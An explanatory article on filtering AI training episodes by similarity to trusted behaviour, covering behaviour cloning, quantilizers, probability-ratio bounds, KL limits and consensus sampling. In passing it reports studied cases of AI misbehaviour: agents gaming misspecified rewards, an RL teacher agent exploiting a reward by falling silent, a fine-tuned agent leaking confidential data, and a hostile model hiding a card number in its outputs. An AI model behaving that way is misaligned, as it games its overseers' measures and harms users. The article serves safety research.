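# Filtering Training Episodes by Similarity to Trusted Behaviour

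## What the filter does and what it assumes

Filtering training episodes by similarity to trusted behaviour cleans the data from which an AI system learns to act. Developers start with a small set of recordings they trust, measure how closely every other recording resembles that set, and exclude those that differ too much. They hope that a system never trained on reckless or malicious behaviour will be less likely to show it. Robotics groups apply the method to recorded robot runs, and language-model developers apply it, or similar methods, to conversations, written answers and the logs of software agents. The method has no settled name, and researchers in different fields call it retrieval, data curation, data selection or positive-unlabelled learning. Most of them aim to improve skill rather than safety, which matters when interpreting their results.

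Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the mechanism in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, using a three-fingered robot that has to lift a cube and hold it at a target position and orientation. One of their lifting datasets held 2,395 recorded runs, with no labels showing which controller produced each run. About half came from a single expert controller and the rest from other controllers of varying skill. As trusted examples they took the 0.4% of runs (about ten) with the highest reward, a running score for how well the robot is doing. They then trained classifiers to estimate the probability that a given movement in a given situation came from the expert, averaged that probability over each run, and kept the runs whose average cleared a cut-off. The kept runs served as the trusted examples for the next round. The filter kept 204 runs after one round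 and 1,203 after four. Those 1,203 included 9 runs from other controllers and all but 4 of the expert's.

On the real robot, a controller trained on the filtered lifting runs scored 0.65 on a normalised scale, against 0.31 for one trained on the whole mixed pool. However, the ten starting runs were chosen for their high reward and not vetted by hand, and the rejected runs were mostly clumsy or in someone else's style. The experiment shows that a few examples can be enough to separate one source of behaviour from a large mixture, which a safety filter would need to do, but it did not test safety.

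### The terms

An episode is one complete recorded attempt at a task, such as a robot's run, a conversation, or a model's answer with its reasoning. Many papers call it a trajectory. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

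Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded episodes. With $N$ episodes, the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \dots + \ell_N(\theta)}{N}, \qquad \ell_i(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on episode $i$, summed over its steps $t$. The term $a_{i,t}$ is the action recorded at step $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is everything observed and done up to that point. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions, whether or not they were wise. A dangerous manoeuvre therefore counts as much as a careful one, which is the problem the filter tries to address.

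Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning a language model on recorded episodes is behaviour cloning too. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) describes this for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each action is a string of tokens (words or word fragments), and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

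In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, receives a reward, and is updated to make rewarded behaviour more probable. Here, a rollout is an episode that the model being trained produces itself, though Santana and many others use the word for any episode. Rollouts change as the model changes, so a filter has to run repeatedly during training. It can, for instance, screen rollouts, which means excluding flagged ones from the update without penalising them.

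### Five steps from trusted examples to a trained policy

Nearly every version of the method goes through the same steps.

1. Assemble a trusted set, the vetted examples against which everything else will be compared.
2. Choose a representation, meaning the numbers that stand for each episode. These may be raw joint angles, a network's internal activations or something more elaborate.
3. Compute a similarity score for each episode in the pool.
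4. Set a cut-off, either as a score or as a fraction of the data to keep.
5. Train on what remains, often together with the trusted set itself.

The last two steps amount to weighting each episode's contribution to the cloning loss. A hard filter gives accepted episodes a weight of one and rejected episodes a weight of zero. A soft filter uses fractional weights, so doubtful episodes still contribute in part.

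Each step requires a judgement, so the method is less mechanical than the order of the steps makes it look. The choice of cut-off is often the least principled of these judgements. Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025), in *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, set their cut-off by experiment or by looking at how the scores were distributed.

Some methods score single moments and others score whole episodes. When Wang and colleagues classified single moments instead of whole episodes in the cube experiments, accuracy on a real cube-pushing dataset fell from 100% to 77.8%, and the classifier learned nothing useful on the real lifting data. This is plausible because one finger movement is rarely enough to identify the controller behind it, while a few thousand often are. For safety, however, scoring single moments can be better, since one bad second may barely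 change the average score of a long and otherwise good episode.

### Three filtering rules

The most obvious rule keeps episodes that are similar to the trusted examples. Another option is to collect an unsafe reference set, made up of examples of behaviour to avoid, and drop episodes that are similar to those. The two rules can give the same result on every familiar episode and still give different results on strange ones. Suppose a household robot's pool contains a run in which it balances a pan on its elbow, and neither reference set has anything like it. The trusted-set rule would drop this run, and the unsafe-set rule would keep it. The trusted-set rule is therefore more cautious, but it loses variety. The unsafe-set rule protects only against harms that someone thought to include in the reference set.

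The third rule scores each episode by the difference:

score = similarity to the trusted set − similarity to the unsafe set

Subtraction helps when both reference sets share features unrelated to safety. A polite refusal to explain lock-picking and a helpful guide to lock-picking have the same topic and much of the same vocabulary, so a candidate text about locks will be close to both. Subtracting cancels much of this shared similarity, so the score depends more on what distinguishes the two sets. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used the same subtraction with its sign reversed to find innocent-looking training text that weakens a model's refusals. However, the two-sided rule gives the elbow-balanced pan a score near zero, so whether it is kept depends entirely on the cut-off.

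### Four ways to compare episodes

The simplest comparison measures the distance between states and actions directly, such as how far apart the two grippers were and how much the two commands differed. This takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but the result depends heavily on what the recording contains. A camera image has thousands of numbers and a motor command perhaps seven, so the image can dominate the distance. When Wang and colleagues fed raw states and actions to their classifier, it made almost no use of the actions until they compressed the states.

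The second approach compresses episodes using a learned embedding. A neural network turns each episode, or each moment of it, into a short list of numbers, placing similar inputs close together, and the filter measures the distance between lists. In *Behavior Retrieval*, Du, Nair and colleagues (2023) did this for pairs of states and actions, but acknowledged that general visual resemblance can miss what matters to the task. For text, He and colleagues compared the directions of the language model's internal activations at the last token of each answer.

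The third option is to score each candidate episode by its likelihood under a model of the trusted source. With language models this takes little extra computation, because they already assign a probability to every token. Dang and colleagues trained a model on the opening stretches of recorded command-line sessions, then used it to score the later stretches by average log-probability. Further training on the likelier half of these continuations gave 121 successful attempts at test tasks, compared with 112 for the less likely half. In another setting the difference was only 122 to 120. They interpret the score as compatibility with what the model had already learned and explicitly not as a measure of quality. That seems right, because a model of a careless source would give careless episodes high scores.

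A nearest-neighbour filter is a crude likelihood filter. Kernel density estimation places a small bell-shaped bump on every trusted example, and the total height of the bumps at any point estimates how often the trusted source produces something like that. Xie and colleagues show that as the bumps become infinitely narrow, only the nearest trusted example counts, and the estimate ranks candidates just as distance to the nearest neighbour does. A single odd example in the trusted set can then let in everything that resembles it. Xie and colleagues use wider bumps, and they also divide by the density of the pool so that behaviour isn't selected merely because it is common there. The cube classifier makes a similar comparison, since its output rises with how much likelier a movement is under the expert than under a set of artificial decoys.

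The fourth comparison looks at gradients. The gradient of an episode is the list of parameter changes that training on it would call for. If two episodes push the parameters in the same direction, training on one also makes the model better at reproducing the other, even if the two look nothing alike. He and colleagues derive this from a first-order approximation. After one small training step on example $z$, with step size $\eta$, the loss on another example $z'$ drops by about

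$$\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. The attraction for safety is plain, because this score concerns what an episode would do to the model and the other three concern what the episode contains. But the approximation holds for one small step from the current parameters, and real training takes many.

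Influence functions go further and estimate how a measured result from the finished model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate which simulated demonstrations would make a robot's successful runs more likely.

### Neighbouring techniques

Several other methods are also called filtering or aim at the same result, so readers can easily credit one method with evidence for another.

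A filter on task success keeps episodes that achieved their goal, whatever they looked like. *DiscoDemo* (2026) describes one for robot demonstrations, which keeps a run if it completed the task and passed checks on such things as the size and duration of contact forces. The force check doesn't use a trusted set, and an unfamiliar but successful run can pass. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for Writer's AI model. Before fine-tuning, the training episodes had to pass structural checks, a model that verifies task success and a panel of two judging models. The developers built these checks for quality and count the removal of looping or off-task behaviour as a safety benefit.

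On the real lifting task, cloning the top 10% of runs by reward scored 0.32, about half what Wang and colleagues got by filtering on resemblance. They argue that selection by reward works when the expert clearly outscores everyone else, the expert's share of the data is known, and rewards carry little noise. Filtering on resemblance, in contrast, may rate a run highly because it matches the expert's style, even if it ends with the cube on the floor.

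A run-time safety filter corrects a robot's actions as they happen and leaves the recordings unchanged. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe one for a small drone. It uses a model of the drone's motion to check whether a proposed command could lead the drone to violate set limits, and if so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. They also train policies with the filter switched on, and warn that such a policy may come to depend on it. A data filter has finished its work before the robot moves, so it can't correct the robot's actions.

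Drift penalties are another separate family of methods. They add a term to the training objective that penalises the policy for moving away from some reference behaviour. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of regularisation as a common remedy in reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, where policies tend to choose actions the data never covered. The penalty can restrain the policy without removing any episodes, even bad ones. Developers can combine it with a data filter, but they then need a separate experiment to find out which of the two produced the result.

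### Three assumptions

The method can make a system safer only if the trusted set is free of bad behaviour and broad enough. With only 0.1% of the pool (two or three runs) as starting examples, the cube classifier failed completely on the real lifting data. Breadth also matters for recovering from errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that behaviour cloning covers the states in the demonstrations but not the unfamiliar ones a policy reaches through its own errors, such as a slightly misaligned grasp. If every trusted run is flawless, none shows how to recover from a bad grasp, and a strict filter may well remove the pool's recoveries along with its blunders.

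The similarity score also has to reflect the differences that matter. Two recordings of a robot handing someone a cup of tea can match in nearly every frame and differ only in whether the tea spills on the person. Any of the four comparisons might rate them as nearly identical, yet rate two safe handovers as dissimilar because they took place in different kitchens under different light. The choice of representation determines which features count towards similarity, often without anyone having deliberately chosen them.

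The last assumption is that a model trained on clean data behaves cleanly. There is evidence against this. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned a language model on synthetic agent episodes in which some steps were harmful, such as gaining access to resources without authorisation. In a test scenario, the model then leaked confidential information 24.9% of the time, up from 4.6% before fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on the same episodes with every harmful step removed, it still leaked 24.6% of the time. Dixit removed only the harmful steps, whereas a similarity filter would try to reject the whole episode, so the experiment tests a related method. But a similarity filter can reject only the episodes its score flags, and a reader would find nothing harmful in the trimmed ones.

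## How far closeness to trusted behaviour can limit harm

If a trusted source rarely does harm, data that stays close to its behaviour should rarely contain harm either. How rarely depends on what "close" means, and for some definitions there is an exact answer. These definitions all use a trusted distribution $D$, which gives the probability that the trusted source would produce each possible episode. In practice we can only estimate $D$, by fitting a model to a trusted set sampled from it, but it is easiest to start by assuming $D$ is known.

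### Choosing from the best of what a trusted source would do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. It might crash the market in the process because its score does not account for crashes.

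A $q$-quantilizer ranks the possible actions, which can be whole episodes, by the designers' score. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution, keeping the trusted source's relative odds. With $q = 1$, it imitates the trusted source. As $q$ approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser restricted to actions the trusted source might conceivably take.

Write $Q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer picks action $a$. Actions outside the top fraction have $Q(a) = 0$. The trusted probabilities of the actions inside it add up to $q$, so dividing each by $q$ makes them add up to one, and $Q(a) = D(a)/q$. (An action that straddles the boundary gets a smaller share.) No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was:

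$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $C(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of an action. Multiplying both sides by $C(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[C]$$

so the expected cost rises at most $1/q$-fold. If $C$ is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for the rest, expected cost is just the probability of harm. A source that does harm 0.1% of the time, quantilized at $q = 0.1$, does harm at most 1% of the time. The inequality holds for every non-negative cost at once, so it covers harms that nobody thought to list. The worst case arises when all the harmful actions sit in the top tenth, which isn't far-fetched, since harmful shortcuts often score well.

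A quantilizer also achieves the highest average score possible when no action $a$ may have a probability above $D(a)/q$. It gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, starting with the best, until the total reaches 1.

The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw $N$ samples from a trusted model and keep the best, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests. A given action $a$ can be chosen only if it appears in one of the $N$ draws, which happens with probability at most $N \cdot D(a)$, so harm rises at most $N$-fold. This bound doesn't determine how large $N$ should be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when the score is only a proxy, true quality under such methods typically rises with $N$ and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same problem by lowering the scores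 of untypical responses, which corrects the ranking without changing the sampling.

Critics doubt that quantilizers offer a worthwhile balance of power and safety. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its trusted model to the extent that it is more powerful. Getting a one-in-a-thousand result takes about a thousand samples and can increase harm up to a thousandfold. A commenter replies that quantilizers should be compared with systems that don't sample from trusted behaviour at all, and that the larger worry is a trusted distribution that turns out to be unsafe.

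A quantilizing agent can do much better than a pure maximiser. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small grid world in which one tile displayed a reward of 1 but was actually worth nothing, while one, two or four other tiles were actually worth 0.9. A standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on the false tile. A quantilizing agent collected a similar amount of displayed reward and much more true reward, though with much more variance.

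### What happens over many decisions

The factor $1/q$ applies to each unit the method selects, so it compounds when the method filters several parts of an episode separately. Suppose a trusted source makes ten independent yes-or-no decisions per episode, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and harm follows only if all ten are "yes". That happens in one of every 1,024 episodes, or about 0.1% of the time. Filtering whole episodes at $q = 0.5$ can at most double this rate, to about 0.2%. If each decision is filtered separately at $q = 0.5$ and "yes" always scores higher, every decision comes out "yes" and harm is certain. The rate of harm is then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times higher, which is the largest increase ten such filters allow.

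The limit is tighter when the total harm is a sum of small, separate harms. If the ten decisions are independent and each can cause its own harm, the expected harm from each at most doubles, and so does the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization along these lines for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, and gives an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. But a developer would have to know that the harms add up this way, and many of the harms that matter in agents do not. Moving a file, changing a permission and opening a network connection may each be harmless alone but harmful together.

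Choosing between scoring single moments and scoring whole episodes is harder because a guarantee for each moment may provide no guarantee for the whole episode.

### Filtering a pool from an untrusted source

A quantilizer draws from the trusted distribution. A data filter has to work on a pool that came from somewhere else, with a distribution $p$ of its own that may contain plenty of harm. It can still get a guarantee if it accepts each episode $x$ with probability

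$$\min\left(1, \frac{c\,D(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant that the developers choose. Episodes that the pool produces far more often than the trusted source would get through only occasionally.

The chance that the pool yields $x$ and the filter accepts it is $p(x)$ times this probability, which comes to $\min(p(x), c\,D(x))$ and so can't exceed $c\,D(x)$. Adding these chances up over all episodes gives the overall acceptance rate, $Z$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the distribution of accepted episodes, $A$:

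$$A(x) = \frac{\min(p(x),\, c\,D(x))}{Z} \le \frac{c}{Z}\,D(x)$$

With $c = 2$ and $Z = 0.4$, harm is at most five times as common in the accepted data as in the trusted source. If 0.1% of the trusted source is harmful, at most 0.5% of the accepted data is. Developers can measure $Z$ by counting the episodes they accept, so they can calculate this multiple without knowing which episodes are harmful. Lowering $c$ never raises the multiple, but it leaves less data.

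The more common rule is to keep $x$ whenever $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Likelihood filters do this, and nearest-neighbour filters do it approximately. This rule has no such guarantee, because it ignores how often the pool produces the episode. If the pool always produces the same harmful episode, and the trusted source gives that episode probability 0.001, then any $t$ below 0.001 lets the whole pool through. Harm rises from 0.1% under the trusted source to 100% in the filtered data. Raising $t$ does not reliably fix this. If the trusted source has a million equally likely good answers, it gives each a probability of one in a million, so a threshold strict enough to stop the harmful episode would also stop all the good ones.

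The ratio rule can't help when every episode in the pool is harmful. With $c = 2$ it accepts one episode in 500, and the factor $c/Z$ is 1,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Developers can at least take the tiny acceptance rate as a warning. The rule is more useful in a mixed pool. Suppose half the episodes come from the trusted source and half are copies of the harmful one. A threshold low enough to keep the good episodes also keeps the copies, so about half the accepted episodes are harmful. The ratio rule with $c = 1$ keeps every good episode but only about one copy in 500, so about 0.2% of the accepted episodes are harmful.

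The same inequality holds for a hard filter that keeps $x$ only when $p(x) \le c\,D(x)$, with the filter's own acceptance rate in place of $Z$, so episodes need not be accepted at random. The filter does need to use the ratio of $D(x)$ to the pool's density $p(x)$. Xie and colleagues estimate this ratio when they divide by the pool's density to select robot data, although their aim is to improve skill.

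The limit's main weakness is that it relies on estimates of $D(x)$ and $p(x)$. If the estimate of $D(x)$ is ten times too high for some harmful episodes, or the estimate of $p(x)$ is ten times too low, the limit on those episodes is ten times too loose. Estimates of $D(x)$ that are too low don't weaken the guarantee and only make the filter discard more data.

Copyright research already has a similar filter. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given work. If no output is more than $2^k$ times as likely under the model as under the safe model, the same limit holds for any set of outputs, including the set that reproduces the work. One of the paper's methods enforces the limit by rejecting samples. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024)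 notes that this method is computationally practical only when the threshold is high enough.

A guarantee that caps a model's chance of a bad output at a multiple of the trusted source's chance works well for copyright. A model that has never seen a novel is so unlikely to write a page of it by accident that even a million times that chance is negligible. Harm in vetted data may be far more common. If the trusted source does harm 0.1% of the time, a factor of 1,000 raises the cap to 100%, and the guarantee no longer limits harm.

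### Demonstrators whose virtues are hidden too

The bounds so far treat harm as a cost that is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens without that condition. Carey divides what designers want into an explicit reward $U$, which they have written down, and an implicit reward $I$, which they have not. Demonstrations with distribution $D$ are $k$-adequate if

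$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[I(a)] \ge -k$$

In other words, the demonstrators lose at most $k$, on average, on matters missing from the written reward. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then show it in the demonstrations. (Flawed demonstrators, who belong to the discussion of trusted examples, make $k$ larger.)

When the implicit reward is never positive, a $q$-quantilizer's true performance is at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q$, and no other strategy has a better worst case. When the implicit reward can be positive, up to a limit $c$, the guarantee weakens by a further $c(1-q)/q$. For example, suppose one demonstration in a hundred has an implicit reward of −99 and each of the others has an implicit reward of 1. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look faultless. But if the bad demonstration ranks in the top tenth on explicit reward,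 a 0.1-quantilizer picks it a tenth of the time, and the average implicit reward drops to −9.

If the implicit reward has no upper limit, quantilizing provides no guarantee for any $q$ below 1, and only plain imitation keeps its guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

This matters in practice for a safety filter. A warehouse crew might drive their forklifts a little fast but also mop up spills before anyone slips. Selecting their quickest runs would keep the fast driving and lose the mopping. A bound on how often the selected runs contain reckless driving would still hold, but a bound on overall injuries might not. *When to use quantilization* lists further conditions, including that doing modestly better than a human demonstrator is good enough, and leaves whether useful tasks meet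 them to be tested by experiment.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In each task, the quantilizer was in effect a data filter that kept the top fraction $q$ of human-played runs, ranked by explicit reward. A network was then trained to imitate those runs. This method is related to similarity filtering, since it starts with trusted runs and selects among them by score.

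| Task | Recorded runs | Reward the learner saw | What the designers wanted | Quantilizer against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | position to the right | reach the finish quickly | somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | forward lean | stay up and travel forward | substantially better at $q = 0.01$, little different at larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | somewhat worse |

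Agents that maximised the explicit reward gamed it in all three tasks. The hopper, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time, but they clearly beat imitation in only one task, a much weaker record than the abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines" suggests. Video Pinball should have been their best task, because it is the only one where the theory offers a guarantee. Carey points out that the learners had a sample of runs, not the full distribution, and that the networks only approximated the quantilizer. Scarce data may also have hurt, since a quarter of the pinball runs is 95 games, which isn't much for a network learning from screen images.

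### When a learned model stands in for the trusted source

In practice developers replace $D$ with a model trained to predict what the trusted source would do. Language-model training often goes a step further, and uses such a model as the base policy from which reinforcement learning may not stray too far. The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$:

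$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which $\pi$ raises or lowers each action's probability, weighted by how often $\pi$ takes the action. A limit on KL divergence caps only this average, whereas the ratio limits above cap the factor for every episode. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 10 nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. If the base policy never takes an action, no policy at a finite KL divergence from it does either. Total variation distance adds up plain differences in probability, so a policy at a small distance from the base policy can still take a disastrous action that the base policy would never take.

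A policy can diverge little from a model that closely imitates trusted behaviour, yet diverge greatly from the trusted behaviour itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* with roughly the following example. A careful driver never runs red lights, but a model of the driver, trained on limited evidence, assigns a 1% chance to running one. The divergence of the driver from the model is about 0.01 nats, which looks like excellent imitation. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes runs red lights and the driver never does.

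Their main theorem shows how an optimiser could exploit such gaps. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose an event $E$ occurs that has never happened before. Then there is a policy that comes as close as one likes to the maximum reward, while its divergence from the imitator stays below a limit proportional to

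$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the reward function, $v$ is the value the policy aims for, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The limit can be low if the reward function and the event are simple to describe.

For every explanation the imitator considers, the proof constructs a second one that predicts the same behaviour until $E$ happens and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. Since $E$ has never happened, the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. The second explanation's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so the imitator must give it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The imitator therefore already assigns some probability to seeking reward after $E$, and a policy that seeks reward only after $E$ incurs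 a limited, one-time divergence.

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in $\Delta$. Adding demonstrations helps only because fewer simple events are then left to occur for the first time. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple new events remain possible for an extremely long time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions absent from enormous datasets.

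One experiment tested whether real systems behave this way, using an agent trained to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and its total divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode of up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Nearly all the divergence came from switching to silence at the start, and staying silent added almost none. A second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

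Ten nats is enough to turn an event with a one-in-22,000 chance into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who answers sentence after sentence with silence, so they conclude that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model imitating them. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than earning the most reward, and because the theorem assumes an ideal imitator that no real network matches.

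A filter that scores episodes by their likelihood under a learned model has the same gap, because its guarantee is about closeness to the model, not to the people whose behaviour the model learned. The gap probably matters more when the episodes were produced by reinforcement learning or by someone trying to beat the filter, since those may well fall where the model is wrong. Recordings of ordinary clumsy work have no particular tendency to fall there.

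### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues favour a remedy in which the imitator deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of explanations of the demonstrator that remain plausible given the evidence, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Wherever the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to defer to the demonstrator.

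If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks. The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero over time, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum even over an infinite future.

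A toy example illustrates how often the imitator might ask for help. The demonstrator picks restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit once there is strong evidence that the choices aren't being made to their taste. The imitator began with about half a million possible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Most steps involved no client, so each run had roughly 12,300 recommendations, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of them.

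A data filter could use the same approach, scoring each episode with several models of the trusted source, taking the lowest score as the estimate of $D(x)$, and sending episodes on which the models disagree to a person. Underestimates preserve the accept-reject guarantee, so it would hold whenever at least one model did not overestimate $D(x)$. The difficulty is knowing that at least one model meets this condition. The full method is computationally infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a handful of models as a substitute where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every explanation that matters.

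### Relying on agreement between models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, also use several models, but allow some of them to be malicious. They assume that at least $s$ out of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. The procedure picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks every model how probable that output was. It accepts the output with probability

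$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If the method accepts no output in $R$ rounds, it gives no answer. An output to which only one model assigns high probability will rarely be accepted. However harm is defined, the chance of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average chance across the $s$ safest models.

The method achieves this by leaving some requests unanswered. How often that happens depends on overlap, meaning how much probability the safe models give to the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of getting no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Twenty rounds lower this bound to about 12%, but they also raise the limit on harm to twenty times the safe models' average. Overlap is high for yes-or-no questions and tightly specified answers. For long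 free-form text it can shrink exponentially with length, because two good writers almost never produce the same page. Long agent episodes presumably have the same problem.

In a test with an image generator, one of three sources hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and by four rounds it had produced a picture for every prompt. This was close to a best case because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the hostile source gave all its probability to its own picture, which made it easy to catch.

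*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method declines to answer too often, and that hostile models can make this worse by assigning very low probabilities to good answers. It proposes a variant that always answers, falling back on the best of the rejected candidates when every round fails. But this adds a term to the limit on harm, equal to the chance that every round fails multiplied by the risk of the fallback. When overlap is low, nearly every attempt ends in the fallback, so requests that the original method would have declined add risk instead.

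### From the data to the network

All of these bounds apply to samples, whether those are the actions a quantilizer picks, the episodes a filter keeps, or the outputs a group of models returns. The bound on accepted episodes would also apply to the behaviour of a network trained on them if the network learned their distribution exactly, but networks don't. They can also learn harmful tendencies from data with nothing harmful in it, as Dixit's leaking agent did.

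Even ordinary copying errors can grow. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recount a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell about a cloned policy with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per action in the situations its demonstrator visited. When the policy acts alone for $T$ steps, it can drift into unfamiliar situations, and the limit on its total error rises to $T^2\varepsilon$. A policy that errs once in 10,000 actions would make an average of about 0.01 errors in a 100-step run if it stayed in familiar situations, but up to one error per run if it drifted out of them.

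## Choosing the trusted examples and dealing with their flaws

Every limit on harm in the filtered data is a multiple of the harm the trusted source does. If the source is careless one time in ten, staying close to its behaviour guarantees very little. Developers therefore have to decide whose behaviour to trust and find out how good it is.

### Whose behaviour to trust

Developers can get trusted examples by recording experts, hiring and screening ordinary workers, reusing an older model whose behaviour they know well, or having reviewers use a written standard to pick good episodes from a mixed pool.

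Experts are the obvious source of trusted examples, but most people become experts by getting results, which isn't the same as taking care. Expertise and care sometimes go together. In *Leveraging the SHRP2 NDS*, Jackson and Arnold (2016) analysed recordings from a large US study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors. At four rural junctions in Pennsylvania, with no queue or cross traffic, more experienced drivers had a 71% chance of coming to a complete stop at the stop sign, against 8% for less experienced ones. However, these figures come from only 79 crossings, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when slowing to 3 mph also counted as a stop.

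Screened workers cost less than experts and produce more varied examples, which improves coverage, but a screening test measures how people work when they know they are being checked. An older model can supply any number of examples with the exact probability of each, which makes it easier to calculate the probability ratio between the trusted source and the pool. But its examples all share the same flaws, and a new model can inherit the older model's traits even when the examples show no sign of them.

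Tesla has used reviewers to select examples of human driving for training its self-driving software. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk in which a Tesla engineer says the company uses data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Workers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". That standard is easy to remember but ambiguous, because passengers give five stars for a smooth, friendly ride, and a passenger who is late for a flight may not mind some speeding.

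Reviewers can also see a fault often without anyone fixing it. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers, who marked good and bad driving in video clips. Five said the clips regularly showed the self-driving software speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. These clips showed the software's driving, not the human examples, so the interviews don't establish that speeding entered the trusted set. But a reviewing team with the same priorities would probably allow examples of speeding into the trusted set.

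### Trusting a source or vetting each episode

Accepting every episode from a trusted source takes little work and preserves natural variety, including recoveries from small mistakes. Vetting each episode takes more work, but it catches good demonstrators' lapses and can find good episodes by mediocre demonstrators.

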